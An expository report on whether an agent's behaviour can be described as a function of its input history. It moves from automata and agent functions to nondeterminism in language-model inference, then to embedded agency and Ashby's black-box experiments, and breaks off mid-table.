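# Determinism and the black-box view of agents: can behaviour be described as a function of input history?

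## What it means to describe an agent by its inputs and outputs

A black-box description of a system lists its inputs and outputs and gives a rule connecting them, without mentioning the system's internal parts. Automata theory, control engineering and artificial intelligence all use such descriptions. In artificial intelligence the system is usually an agent, which *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, defines as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The rule is then a mathematical function that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns what it does next.

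An agent is deterministic if its input history fixes its next action, and stochastic if that history fixes only the probabilities of the possible actions. Many ordinary devices are deterministic in this sense. Whether an observer could work out the function from input history to action is a separate question, as is whether having such a function means that the environment, rather than the agent's own construction, determines what the agent does.

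### A lamp and its button

A lamp with a push button is enough to define the terms. *Agents and Environments*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, lists a lamp as an agent, alongside a robot, a dog, a worm and a corporation. Russell and Norvig remark that viewing a pocket calculator as an agent would hardly help anyone understand calculators. But the lamp is useful here because its internal workings are simple enough to compare with a description of its inputs and outputs.

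Suppose time runs in ticks and a lamp has a button that flips the light with every press. At each tick, the input is 1 if someone presses the button and 0 if nobody does, and the output is then 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. The interface consists of the fixed sets of possible inputs and outputs, here {0, 1} for both, through which a system and its surroundings affect each other. Each symbol received is called an observation and each symbol emitted is called an action, though these terms don't imply that the lamp sees or decides anything. The history is the ordered record of observations so far, including idle ticks. If a timer turns the lamp off after three idle ticks, the history still determines the lamp's action, because the time since the last press can be read from it.

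Suppose the ordinary lamp starts dark and the observations are 1, 0, 1, 1. The light goes on, stays on, goes off and comes on again. It shines exactly when the number of presses so far is odd:

aₜ = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₜ) mod 2

where oₜ is the observation at tick t and aₜ the action. This formula is the lamp's agent function, the mapping from histories to actions. It contains nothing about springs or wires.

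The lamp contains a switch with two positions. The switch's position is the lamp's internal state, meaning whatever inside a system carries the effect of the past into the present. The agent program is the mechanism that computes the agent function on some physical device. The lamp's program stores one bit, flips it at each press, and turns the light on when the bit is 1. Another program could count the presses and test whether the count is odd, and a third could store the whole list of presses and reread it at every tick. All three programs compute the same agent function, so an observer cannot tell from the function which one is in the lamp.

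Russell and Norvig draw the same distinction with a simple vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares, each clean or dirty. Its program is one line: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square. Its function, written out as a table, needs a row for every sequence of percepts (their word for observations). With four possible percepts, the table has 84 rows for sequences of up to three percepts, and infinitely many if their length is unlimited.

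### From mechanism to function and back

The lamp is a special case of a general fact. Take any system with a set of internal states and a fixed starting state s₁. Suppose that at each tick the present state and the present observation together settle both the action and the next state:

aₜ = g(sₜ, oₜ)  and  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, oₜ)

Automata theorists call this a Mealy machine. Every action is a function of the observations up to that tick, which can be proved by induction on t. The state at the first tick is the constant s₁, which depends on no observations. Suppose the state at tick t is some function Fₜ of the earlier observations o₁, …, oₜ₋₁. Then the next state is u(Fₜ(o₁, …, oₜ₋₁), oₜ), which depends only on o₁, …, oₜ. By induction, the state at every tick is a function of the earlier observations. The action at tick t is therefore g(Fₜ(o₁, …, oₜ₋₁), oₜ), a function of o₁, …, oₜ. For the lamp,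 Fₜ is the parity of the presses before tick t, and g adds the latest press.

Under the resulting function, no action depends on a later observation. *Bisimilarity of Open Terms in Stream GSOS* (2018) gives the usual definition of this property, called causality. A function from input streams to output streams is causal if any two input streams that agree on their first n symbols produce outputs that agree on their first n symbols.

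Conversely, every causal function f is the agent function of some machine, namely one that uses the history as its state. The machine starts with the empty list. At each tick it appends the new observation to the list and emits the action that f assigns to the result. In symbols, u(h, o) = ho and g(h, o) = f(ho), where ho is the list h with o added at the end. After t ticks the stored list is o₁, …, oₜ and the machine has just emitted f(o₁, …, oₜ). *Functional Type Expressions of Sequential Circuits with the Notion of Referring Forms* (2024), a paper on circuit design, relies on both directions when it replaces machines with causal functions. In the theory of planning agents, Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, likewise describes the ordinary history-based agent as one that updates its memory by appending to a list.

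A lamp needs only one bit of memory, so storing an ever-growing list of its inputs is wasteful. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) contains the theorem that for each causal function there is exactly one machine, apart from the names of its states, in which every state is reachable from the start and no two states respond identically to all future inputs. For the lamp, that machine is the two-position switch. The machine in the theorem is the smallest one with the right behaviour, but the real device may be built quite differently.

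Some functions of input history cannot be carried out by a device with finitely many internal states. One example is a lamp that must be lit exactly when the numbers of presses and idle ticks so far are equal. After m presses, m idle ticks should turn the light on, but after n presses, with n different from m, the same m idle ticks should leave it off. The device therefore needs a different internal state for every possible number of presses, and no finite device has that many. Every function of input history still has a machine in the mathematical sense, but that machine may be impossible to build.

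Russell and Subramanian gave artificial intelligence its standard version of these definitions in the mid-1990s, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. This limit motivated their work, which aimed to replace the ideal of a perfectly rational agent with that of the best program a given computer can run. They already called the treatment of agents as mappings from percept sequences to actions "fairly standard", but they added a careful account of how a program on a particular machine produces such a mapping. In their account, the machine takes a program, an internal state and a percept, runs for one time step, and returns a new internal state and an action. The program implements an agent function if, for every percept sequence, it emits the actions the function prescribes at the times it prescribes them.

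A program implements an agent function only if it produces each output on time. A program that finds the perfect chess move after the clock has run out does not implement the function that plays perfect chess, because it emits nothing at the tick when the function specifies a move. Russell and Subramanian conclude that far fewer functions are feasible on a given machine than are computable. Limited memory also restricts which functions are feasible. Poole and Mackworth describe a household agent that buys toilet paper when the price falls below 90% of its 20-day average. A controller can store the last 20 prices or, to save memory, a single running estimate that it updates daily. The controller that uses the estimate does not compute the true average, so it places different orders on some price histories and, strictly speaking, has a different agent function.

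An agent described this way can still learn. If its habits change with experience, it still has one fixed function, which assigns different actions to the same observation after different histories. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) prove that any agent can be described as switching between simpler agents as its history grows, and that there are always infinitely many ways to choose the simpler agents. They treat this switching as the behavioural mark of learning. Because so many choices are possible, any particular one is poor evidence of what happens inside the agent.

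### What the proof takes for granted

The induction used three conditions, and each of them can fail for a real lamp.

It needs a known starting state. *Coinductive properties of Lipschitz functions on streams* (2008) states the general point: a machine assigns a separate input–output function to each state in which it might begin. The lamp has two, parity if it starts dark and the reverse of parity if it starts lit. Someone who knows that the button went down three times, and nothing else, cannot say whether the room is light. For the function to exist, the starting state has only to be fixed. For anyone to use the function, they have to know the state, or find it out by looking at the lamp once. (The condition is sufficient and not always necessary. A device that merely repeats its latest observation has the same function from any start.)

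The proof also works only if every influence that crosses the boundary counts as input. Many staircases have a light switch at each end. Someone who records only the lower switch will sometimes see the light change without a recorded press, so the same recorded history can be followed by light or darkness. If each observation is instead a pair of symbols, one per switch, the parity of the total number of presses again determines whether the light is on. Power cuts and worn contacts would also have to count as inputs, and such hidden influences are harder to notice in larger systems. Behaviour can nearly always be made a function of input history by adding inputs, but "input" may then end up meaning anything that affects the device, and saying that behaviour depends on inputs conveys very little.

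Finally, the system must have no private randomness, meaning chance events inside it that leave no trace in the recorded inputs. Suppose the button's contact fails at random on one press in ten. After two presses from a dark start, the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the record of presses doesn't allow a more certain prediction. Here too, one can restore a deterministic function on paper by counting each random failure as an extra observation. In software, what looks like randomness is often deterministic already. A pseudo-random number generator produces numbers that look random but follow from an initial number, the seed, which is part of the starting state. Alexander and Pedersen (2021) point out in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* that many agents that practitioners treat as stochastic are deterministic in this way.

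### Chance and the agent's own past

When an agent's source of randomness is not counted among its inputs, the agent function has to return probabilities. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition now current in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. An interface is a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, each with at least two members. An agent is a function from histories to probability distributions over actions. Abel and colleagues credit the idea to Russell and Subramanian, but they make the output a distribution and include the agent's own past actions in the history as well as its observations.

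Two coin-tossing agents that ignore their observations show why a history must include an agent's past outputs as well as its observations. The first agent tosses a coin once and displays that result at every tick. The second tosses again at every tick and displays the new result. If histories held only observations, the same function would describe both agents, because each displays heads with probability ½ at every tick whatever it has observed. Yet over ten ticks, the first agent displays ten heads with probability ½, while the second does so with probability 1/1,024.

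No other choice of probabilities works either. Suppose the function depends only on observations and gives heads with probability p at the first tick and q at the second, with a separate random draw for each. The repeating agent never produces heads and then tails, so p(1 − q) must be 0, which means p = 0 or q = 1. If p = 0, two heads never occur, and if q = 1, two tails never occur. The repeating agent produces each of these pairs half the time, so no values of p and q can reproduce its behaviour.

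Including past actions in the history removes the difficulty. The function then gives heads probability ½ on the empty history, 1 after any run of heads and 0 after any run of tails. It may return anything after a mixed history such as heads, tails, because that history never arises. This report calls a history "supported" if it can arise when a given agent and a given environment interact (the 2023 paper by Abel and colleagues uses "realizable"). The agent's actual behaviour determines the function's values only on supported histories.

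An agent that acts partly by chance can still be described by a function of its history, as long as its private chance events affect the world only through its actions. For each history with nonzero probability, the function returns the conditional probability of each possible next action, given all the observations and actions so far. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence of actions in response to those observations.

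Alexander and Pedersen use a formula of this kind to blend several agents into one. If πᵢ are the agents and wᵢ their weights, the blended agent takes action y after history h with probability

π(y | h) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(hy) / Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(h)

where Pᵢ(h) is the probability that agent πᵢ produces the actions in h when it receives the observations in h. Now blend "always heads" and "always tails" with weight ½ each. On the empty history heads gets ½. After three heads only the first agent has a non-zero P, and the formula gives ½ / ½ = 1. The result is the coin-repeating agent. For histories where the denominator is zero, Alexander and Pedersen make all actions equally likely, a convention that never affects what happens.

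Game theorists reached the same conclusion in a different way. A player can choose a complete plan at random before the game, or randomise separately at each decision. According to Kuhn's 1953 theorem, as restated in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), every randomisation over plans has an equivalent step-by-step version if and only if the game has perfect recall. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) explains that perfect recall requires the player to remember, at each move, everything she knew and did at her earlier moves. The coin-repeating agent randomises once between two plans, and a history that omits its past actions does not meet the requirement of perfect recall.

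An agent function that gives probabilities doesn't show when a random outcome was settled. Suppose one agent tosses a coin at the first tick but displays nothing until the fifth, when it shows the result. Another agent waits until the fifth tick to toss its coin, then shows the result. The first agent's outcome is settled four ticks earlier, and someone who opened the case could read it before it was displayed. Yet both agents have the same agent function, which gives each result a probability of ½ at the fifth tick.

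For a deterministic agent, past actions add no information to the history of observations if the agent's function is known. The first observation determines the first action, the first two observations determine the second, and so on, so anyone who has the function can fill in the missing actions. Wilson shows that any deterministic agent whose memory update may depend on its own last action is behaviourally equivalent to one whose update does not use that action. Past actions are still evidence for someone who does not yet have the function. For example, someone with a record of the presses so far can work out which of its two states the lamp started in by looking at it once.

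### Three claims in one sentence

"Behaviour is a function of input history" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim, representation, is that some function fits the system. The induction proves this whenever the three conditions hold, and the claim also holds for systems with private randomness if the function outputs probabilities. By the converse, every causal function describes some machine, so representation rules out only actions that depend on future observations. In their 2023 paper, Abel and colleagues define an agent this way, acknowledge how much the definition leaves out, and contrast it with a mechanistic account of agency.

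Prediction is more ambitious, since the observer must be able to find the function. *Intelligent Agents* describes a method that works in principle, which is to try every percept sequence and record the action, repeating each trial many times if the agent randomises. For a lamp with a button, a table of all histories of up to 20 ticks has 2,097,150 rows, and the experimenter has to return the lamp to its starting state before each new trial. The finished table still doesn't show what the lamp will do at tick 21. A lamp whose contact jams on its thousandth press will behave like a sound one in every test with fewer than a thousand presses.

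The remaining claim is that inputs have more causal influence on what an agent does than its internal structure has. The existence of the function doesn't support this claim. In a = f(h), h is the input history, and the agent's structure determines f. A latch in place of the lamp's switch would turn the light on at the first press and ignore the rest. After one press the light is on with either device, but after two it is on only with the latch. So the second press affects the light with the switch but not with the latch, and the choice of device makes a difference after two presses but not after one. We can't say whether inputs or structure matter more until we specify which presses and which devices we are comparing.

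The existence of a function describing an agent's behaviour is doubtful evidence that the environment controls the agent, because the environment can be described in the same way. Abel and colleagues define an environment as a function from histories to probabilities of observations, and they note in the 2025 paper that swapping the two sets of the interface turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Suppose a person presses a lamp's button whenever the room is dark. Each is the other's environment, so if the existence of such a function showed that the person controls the lamp, it would also show that the lamp controls the person. If the room starts dark, the person presses the button once and the light stays on. Both the person's rule and the lamp's wiring are needed to explain why the person never presses it again.

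## A language model that answers one prompt in different ways

Users of a chatbot see only some of what affects its answers, so it can look random to them even when it is deterministic from the point of view of the company running it.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

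pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support model choosing between looking up an order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At T = 0.5 the first option rises to 0.869. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats "temperature zero" as an instruction to take the token with the highest score.

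At temperature zero, a language model's answer should be a function of the prompt, because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it is in use. The prompt determines the first token, the prompt and the first token determine the second, and so on.

### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Horace He and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published the results in a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

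All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's birth date as May 11, 1918. They first differed at token 103, where 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later.

Graphics processors (GPUs) divide a calculation among many cores. Some GPU operations add the cores' results in order of arrival, so the total can vary from run to run. A language model rarely needs these operations to produce text, although they are a popular explanation for its varying answers. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical to the last bit every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) likewise found inference on NVIDIA GPUs deterministic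 unless the software calls operations that add results in order of arrival.

The actual cause begins with rounding. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In the post's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 0.1 to such a large number changes none of the stored digits, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

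The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers to be added. If the row is alone in its batch, the software splits it between two processors, which add two numbers each and then combine their results. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work to give each processor whole rows, which it adds from left to right.

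Suppose the machine keeps three significant digits and adds the row 1230, 4, 4, 4 from left to right. 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230, and the same happens with the next two fours, so the total is 1230. If other people's requests cause the machine to split the same row between two processors, the first adds 1230 + 4 and again gets 1230, but the second gets 4 + 4 = 8. Their sum, 1238, rounds to 1240. The exact total is 1242.

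In a real model the differences are far smaller relative to the total, and they matter only when two tokens have nearly the same score. Even so, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. After one token changes, the rest of the answer usually changes too, because each token becomes part of the model's input for the next. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same requests run one at a time and under a load of six requests a second. The two answers to a request commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most differed again almost immediately.

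Earlier requests can also affect an answer. Many servers keep a cache of intermediate results, which they reuse when a new request begins with text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests of ten combinations of model and software on 80 multi-step tasks. The tests ran at temperature zero with one request at a time, so the batch never varied. Without reuse between requests, repeated runs produced identical tokens. Turning reuse on changed the course of 36.2% to 91.2% of the tasks, depending on the combination.

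The cached runs also gave repeatable outputs when the researchers restored the cache to the same contents before each trial. With the cache at its default settings, two fresh servers that received the same tasks in the same order produced the same 52,757 tokens. The cache is part of the server's internal state, and a user who doesn't know its contents is like someone who doesn't know whether the lamp started lit or dark.

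The company can therefore describe its server as a function of all the requests it has received since it started, along with their timing. An individual user knows only one of those requests, and no function of that request alone fits the 80 answers about Feynman.

### Three ways to repair the description

One repair is to count the batch as an input. Xin and colleagues write the output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

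where x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model with its weights, D the hardware and software, and T a group of settings chosen in advance (not the temperature). B covers the other requests in the batch, the request's position among them and whatever the cache supplies. Writing B into the formula doesn't slow the server down. It doesn't help users predict an answer either, because they can't see B, and the company could disclose it only by revealing something about other people's requests.

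Another repair is to change the machine so that B has no effect. If the software always splits the row of four numbers in two, the total is 1240 in any batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's main operations on this principle, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, with one GPU generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version 55 and an improved version 42.

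Other engineers adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model's software has the same property with minimal loss of speed. The loss can be large on existing servers. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines.

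Much of the work in 2026 has aimed to reduce this slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens the fast way, recompute them in groups of fixed size, and discard any that differ. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast routines but pad every batch to the same size during generation. In one comparison, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with routines unaffected by batch size, and 32.6 with padding. Xin and colleagues fix only the few choices through which the batch affects the arithmetic. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, instead do all calculations in a more precise number format. This makes the differences smaller, but the order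 of addition can still affect the result.

It is hard to be sure that such a repair has removed every source of variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a server deterministic if, for a fixed model and setup, two requests with the same prompt and random state always get identical scores at every position both have reached. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. With the model Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed some comparisons in every category of test. In both vLLM configurations, changing the size of the pieces in which the server read a long prompt changed the scores in all 90 comparisons.

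Qin and colleagues then built a server for which they could prove the property. Their proof, like the one for the lamp, is an induction over time steps. It mainly requires that everything in the cache equal what the server would compute afresh. Such a cache saves time but adds no information to the text the model has read. The proof assumes a fixed setup, and Zhao and colleagues likewise make no promise about what happens if the hardware, software version or number format changes.

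The remaining option is to leave the machine as it is and describe only probabilities. Based on the experiment, the model outputs "Queens" at token 103 with a probability of about 0.992. Users can estimate this without the company's help, but the figure depends on server traffic during the test and might be different at a busier hour. Two requests sent at the same moment may also share a batch, in which case their answers aren't independent.

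### A random number as an extra input

At temperatures above zero, the software deliberately picks tokens at random. Hydari and Iqbal describe the usual method, which lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. In the customer-support example, looking up the order covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637, escalating the case covers 0.637 to 0.839, asking for clarification covers 0.839 to 0.981, and denying the request covers the rest. The software then generates a number u between 0 and 1 and chooses the option whose stretch contains u. If u is 0.7, the model escalates the case. Two identical copies of the model that get the same prompt and the same series of u's will write the same answer, as long as their arithmetic agrees.

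Any agent that chooses at random from a finite set of actions has a description of this kind. Let π(aᵢ | h) be the probability of action aᵢ after history h, with the agent's own past actions included in h. Let Fᵢ(h) be the sum of the first i of these probabilities, with F₀(h) = 0. Now define a deterministic function of h and u:

f(h, u) = aᵢ  when  Fᵢ₋₁(h) ≤ u < Fᵢ(h)

Suppose we draw a new u at each tick, uniformly from [0, 1) and independently of everything that has happened so far. The probability that f returns aᵢ is the length of its stretch, Fᵢ(h) − Fᵢ₋₁(h), which equals π(aᵢ | h). The function and the original agent therefore have the same probabilities at every step and, by the chain rule, for every sequence of actions.

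This equivalence is not evidence that the world is deterministic. The construction works for any probabilities, including those of an agent that decides by consulting a Geiger counter, whether every radioactive decay has a hidden cause or no prior cause at all. It moves the randomness out of the agent and into u without explaining where u comes from.

The function f isn't unique, either. For example, an agent might observe a 0 or a 1 and then display heads or tails, each with probability ½ whatever it observed. One possible function gives heads whenever u is below ½. Another gives heads after a 0 when u is below ½, and after a 1 when u is ½ or more. Both reproduce the agent's probabilities, but with u held fixed, changing the observation never changes the result under the first function and always changes it under the second. Nobody can tell from a record of observations and actions which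 function is right, because the record doesn't include u. In a language model's software, u is an actual number that an engineer can log and reuse with a different prompt. If u is only a mathematical device, there may be no fact about what the agent would have done on that occasion after a different observation.

### Influences that bypass the inputs

An engineer can list factors such as batches, caches and random numbers. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise a more general difficulty about drawing a line between an agent and its surroundings. They compare two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. They model agents like him with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, in which each action is a function of all earlier actions, observations and rewards. Emmy is inside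 the world she is trying to influence. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

This is a problem for black-box descriptions, because the world can change such an agent without sending it an observation. Someone could open the lamp's case and replace the switch with a latch, which would change how the lamp responds to later presses without anyone touching the button. An engineer who edits a language model's weights, or a fault that flips a bit in its memory, can have a similar effect. Two copies of a model could then give different answers to identical prompts, because the agent function of one has changed.

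It can also be unclear what counts as an agent's output. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if the world contains two copies of an agent running the same program with the same experiences, the agent may seem to control both copies' actions or only its own, depending on where one draws the boundary around it.

An obvious reply is to count the new latch, the edited weights and the flipped bit as inputs, which makes behaviour a function of input history again. The formula in *Detent* already lists the model's weights among the things the output depends on. This reply defends the claim that some function exists, but it does less to answer Demski and Garrabrant, whose main concern is how an agent in Emmy's position should choose. An outside observer may be able to list everything that affects Emmy, but that doesn't give Emmy a way to compare her options as if she stood outside the world.

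Widening the boundary also makes the claim harder to test. If the prompt is the only input, the Feynman experiment repeated the same history 1,000 times and produced different answers, which refutes the claim that the answer is a function of that history. If the complete state of the server is also an input, the same history may never occur twice, in which case some function will fit any set of answers. Testing the wider claim requires repeating the wider history, as the researchers did when they restored the cache.

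If the boundary of the input is wide enough to include the weights, the function describes the machinery that would run any model of the same design, rather than one particular model. The difference between a good model and a bad one then becomes a difference in input. If every particle in the machine counts as input, the function is the laws of physics, which are the same for a lamp and a chatbot. Inputs would then determine behaviour, but only because the agent's internal structure has become one of them.

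The best place to draw the boundary between a model and its inputs depends on the purpose. Whatever stays fixed during the period of interest usually belongs inside, and whatever varies and can be recorded is usually best treated as an input. The weights belong inside when a person is chatting with a model, but they are an input when an engineer compares last month's version with this month's.

### Where a model with tools and memory ends

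Companies now sell language models that can search databases, run programs and keep notes between conversations. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides such an agent into a learned core, the language model, and a runtime, the ordinary software around it. The title alludes to Descartes' separation of mind and body, although here the division is between two parts of the agent's software. The runtime assembles the prompts, stores the notes, operates the tools, and controls when the agent retries or stops. The core and the runtime exchange text, and in the strictest designs the core has no information about the runtime's rules unless the runtime puts them into the prompt.

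Suppose a customer-support agent keeps a note that a customer has already had a refund. If the boundary includes only the core, the note is an observation, because it reaches the model as text in the prompt. If the boundary also includes the runtime, the note is part of the agent's internal state, and the observations are the customer's messages and whatever the order database returns. People could therefore describe the same event by saying that the agent remembered the refund or that it read about it.

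The choice of boundary also affects what an experiment measures. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on how the runtime words its prompts, stores its notes and handles errors. Suppose an engineer changes the format of the notes and the agent makes fewer mistakes. The same data can be explained by better inputs from the environment to an unchanged agent, if the boundary is around the core, or by a better structure in the agent itself, if the boundary is around the whole product.

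Training can move parts of an agent across the cut between core and runtime. As developers train models on the results of long tasks with tools, the models learn rules that the runtime used to enforce, such as when to stop or which tool to use. For example, the runtime of the customer-support agent might halt it after three failed searches, and a later model might learn to stop after three failures by itself. The stopping rule would then have moved from the runtime into the core. Customers would see the same behaviour from both versions, and if the company sold core and runtime as one product, they could not tell which version they were using.

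## A sealed machine tested from outside, and one seen only in use

Someone who can't look inside a machine can still learn about it by trying different inputs and recording what it does. An experimenter who chooses every input can learn the most this way. An observer who didn't choose the inputs, and has just a record of the machine in use, can learn about only some parts of its behaviour.

### Ashby's box

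The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, traced the experimenter's problem to electrical engineering. An engineer has a sealed box and must work out what he can about its contents by applying any voltage he likes to the input terminals and watching the output terminals. Ashby mentions a defective secret bomb-sight that someone had to judge worth repairing or not without opening it.

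The engineer's evidence is a list of the box's inputs and outputs in order of time, which Ashby calls a protocol. In his example, the inputs are α and β, the outputs are f, g, h and j, and the protocol has 17 entries, each with one input and one output. Listed separately, they are:

Inputs: α α α α α β β β α α β α β β α β α

Outputs: g j f f f f h h h j f h j f h j f

Sorting the 16 transitions by the input and output that came before them gives a table of what followed:

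| Input | after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | ? | h | f |

Whenever a combination of input and output recurred, the same output followed, so the box has behaved deterministically so far. One entry is missing because the experimenter never applied β while the box displayed g. He can't fill it in now, because no entry in the table leads to g. Ashby calls such a state inaccessible. His examples are an enemy mine that explodes during examination and an animal that has learned something during an experiment. A psychologist can start again with another animal of the same species, but an engineer with only one box can't.

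In this example the output shows everything relevant about the box's present state. Usually some of the state is hidden, and then the same input and output can be followed by different outputs. Ashby's simplest case is a pendulum 40 cm long. If the experimenter releases it at 30° from the vertical, it is at 10° after a quarter of a second and at −24° after another quarter. If he releases it at 10°, it is at 3° a quarter of a second later. So the angle alone doesn't determine the next angle, but the angle and velocity together do. Someone who can record only angles can use the previous angle in place of the velocity, because two successive angles show how fast the pendulum is moving.

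The past can stand in for other hidden parts in the same way. Ashby describes a calculator that will print 1 or 2 depending on how a spot on a magnetic tape is magnetised, which depends on whether the operator closed a switch ten minutes ago. An observer who can see the tape predicts the output from the machine's present state, but one who can't has to ask what happened to the switch, and will say that the machine has a memory. Similarly, a visitor is puzzled when a friend's dog cringes in a corner as a car goes by, until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago.

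Ashby concludes that memory is a relation between a system and an observer, rather than a wholly objective property of the system. He is right about explanations, since one observer has to mention the past and the other doesn't. But the magnetised spot is on the tape regardless of who is looking. The two observers disagree only about whether to describe the machine by its internal state or by its input history.

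### Building the smallest machine

The observer who can't see the tape needs to know one fact about the past, the position of the switch ten minutes ago, and can ignore the rest. The general question is which differences between histories matter. For a deterministic machine with agent function f, two histories h and h′ are equivalent if

f(hw) = f(h′w)  for every non-empty sequence w of further observations

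where hw is the history h followed by w. This relation is known as Nerode equivalence, after the mathematician Anil Nerode, who worked on automata in the 1950s. A causal state is a class of equivalent histories, so that the machine would respond identically to every possible continuation after any history in the class. If the machine acts partly by chance, equivalent histories must give the same probabilities for its future actions.

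Suppose a lamp is lit at a tick only if someone presses its button at that tick and pressed it at each of the two ticks before. As before, 1 stands for a press and 0 for an idle tick. We can find the smallest machine for this lamp by going through the histories, shortest first, and checking whether each is equivalent to an earlier one.

- Before any observation, it takes three presses to light the lamp. Call this causal state A.
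- After 0, it still takes three presses, so this history also belongs to A.
- After 1, two more presses are enough. The continuation 11 lights the lamp here but not from A, so this is a new causal state, B.
- After 10, the earlier press no longer counts, and the history belongs to A.
- After 11, one more press is enough, which makes a third causal state, C.
- After 110, the lamp is back in A. After 111, one more press keeps it lit and an idle tick turns it off, exactly as after 11, so the history belongs to C.

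Every one-tick extension of A, B and C now leads to A, B or C, so there are no more causal states to find. The machine is:

| State | Idle tick | Press |
|---|---|---|
| A | dark, go to A | dark, go to B |
| B | dark, go to A | dark, go to C |
| C | dark, go to A | lit, go to C |

Any device that computes this function has at least three internal states. If two histories leave a device in the same internal state, it will respond identically to whatever comes next, so they are equivalent. Each internal state that the device can reach therefore belongs to exactly one causal state, though several may belong to the same one. For example, a lamp might count consecutive presses up to 1,000 and light up whenever the count is three or more. Of its 1,001 internal states, the 999 from 2 to 1,000 respond alike to further inputs, so they all belong to C.

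Devices that share the three-state table can differ in their materials and wiring as well as in their number of states. Ashby gives the example of a circuit that must conduct only when two relays are both on. Wiring one contact from each relay in series does this, but he cites Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many other networks would do it too. So the causal states an experimenter finds describe the box's behaviour and need not correspond to separate parts inside it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, define a system without referring to parts. In their mathematics, a system is a probability distribution over its next output, together with a rule that gives a new system of the same kind after each output and input. The system's remaining behaviour takes the place of what would ordinarily be its next state.

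### Telling states apart

In the lamp with the three-press rule, a single press separates C from A and B, because only C responds with light. Separating A from B takes two presses. In general, if two states of an n-state machine respond differently to some sequence of inputs, then a sequence of at most n − 1 inputs is enough to show the difference.

To prove this, put states in the same group if they respond identically to every single input. Then regroup them by their responses to every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. Longer sequences can split a group but never join two. If one round splits nothing, no later round will, because a state's response to a longer sequence consists of its first output and the next state's response to the remaining inputs. If any states differ, the first round produces at least two groups, and each later round adds at least one until the splitting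 stops. There can be at most n groups, so the splitting stops by round n − 1. The lamp has three states and needs two rounds, so it meets this bound exactly.

Having a short test for every pair of states doesn't guarantee that a single test can identify the starting state. Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, considered an experimenter who has one copy of a machine and knows its complete table, but not its starting state. *Automata*, a later paper on his result, explains that he found a machine for which no single experiment can tell all the states apart, though every pair can be told apart. The following machine, whose output depends only on its present state, has this property.

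| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
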